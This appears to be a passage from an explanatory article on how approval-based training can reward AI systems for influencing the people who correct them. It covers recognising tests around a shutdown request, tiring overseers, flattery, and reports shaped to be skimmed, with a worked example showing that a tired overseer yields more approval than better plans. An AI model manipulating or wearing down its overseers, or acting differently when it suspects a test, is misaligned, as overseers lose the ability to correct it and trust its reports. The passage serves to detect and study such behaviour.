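Realistic material can make a test harder to recognize. *ShutdownMod* asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. After the stop request, transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. A tester can also compare rates of influence across transcripts that look more or less like tests, and distrust a low rate that appears only in the obvious tests.

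### When approval is the reward

Some systems learn from whether people approve of their work, so the signal that corrects them is also their reward. Exempting that signal is of little use, because if compensation made such a system expect the same score with or without approval, it would no longer learn anything from the approval.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight can weaken without anyone intending it. People who approve one step after another grow tired and start to accept whatever reads fluently. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make later reviews even more superficial.

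The incentive to influence corrections could be strong. Suppose 60% of a system's plans are sound, and an alert overseer approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. The system then wins approval 58% of the time. Making every plan sound would raise this to 90%, but a tired overseer who approves 95% of all plans would raise it to 95% without any improvement in the plans.

Mitchell and colleagues make an argument and review earlier research, but report no new measurements. They cite findings that flattering models endorse users' views more often than other people do, and that users prefer and trust those models more. Users also gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their own beliefs or actions had drifted away from reality. So people reward behaviour that can weaken their judgment, and training on their ratings could reinforce that behaviour as a side effect. These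 findings are not evidence that any system deliberately tires its overseers.

One proposal is to watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and to plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Another is to track whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires, for instance towards reports that are easier to skim. A correlation could mislead, because the work late in a long session may differ from the earlier work. The tester could instead give the agent identical tasks and randomly vary whether its overseer seems alert or tired. If the reports are less informative when the overseer seems tired, the agent is responding to the overseer's condition. If they are equally uninformative in both cases, the cause is a general writing habit, which the developers can correct by rewarding reports that help reviewers find the planted errors.
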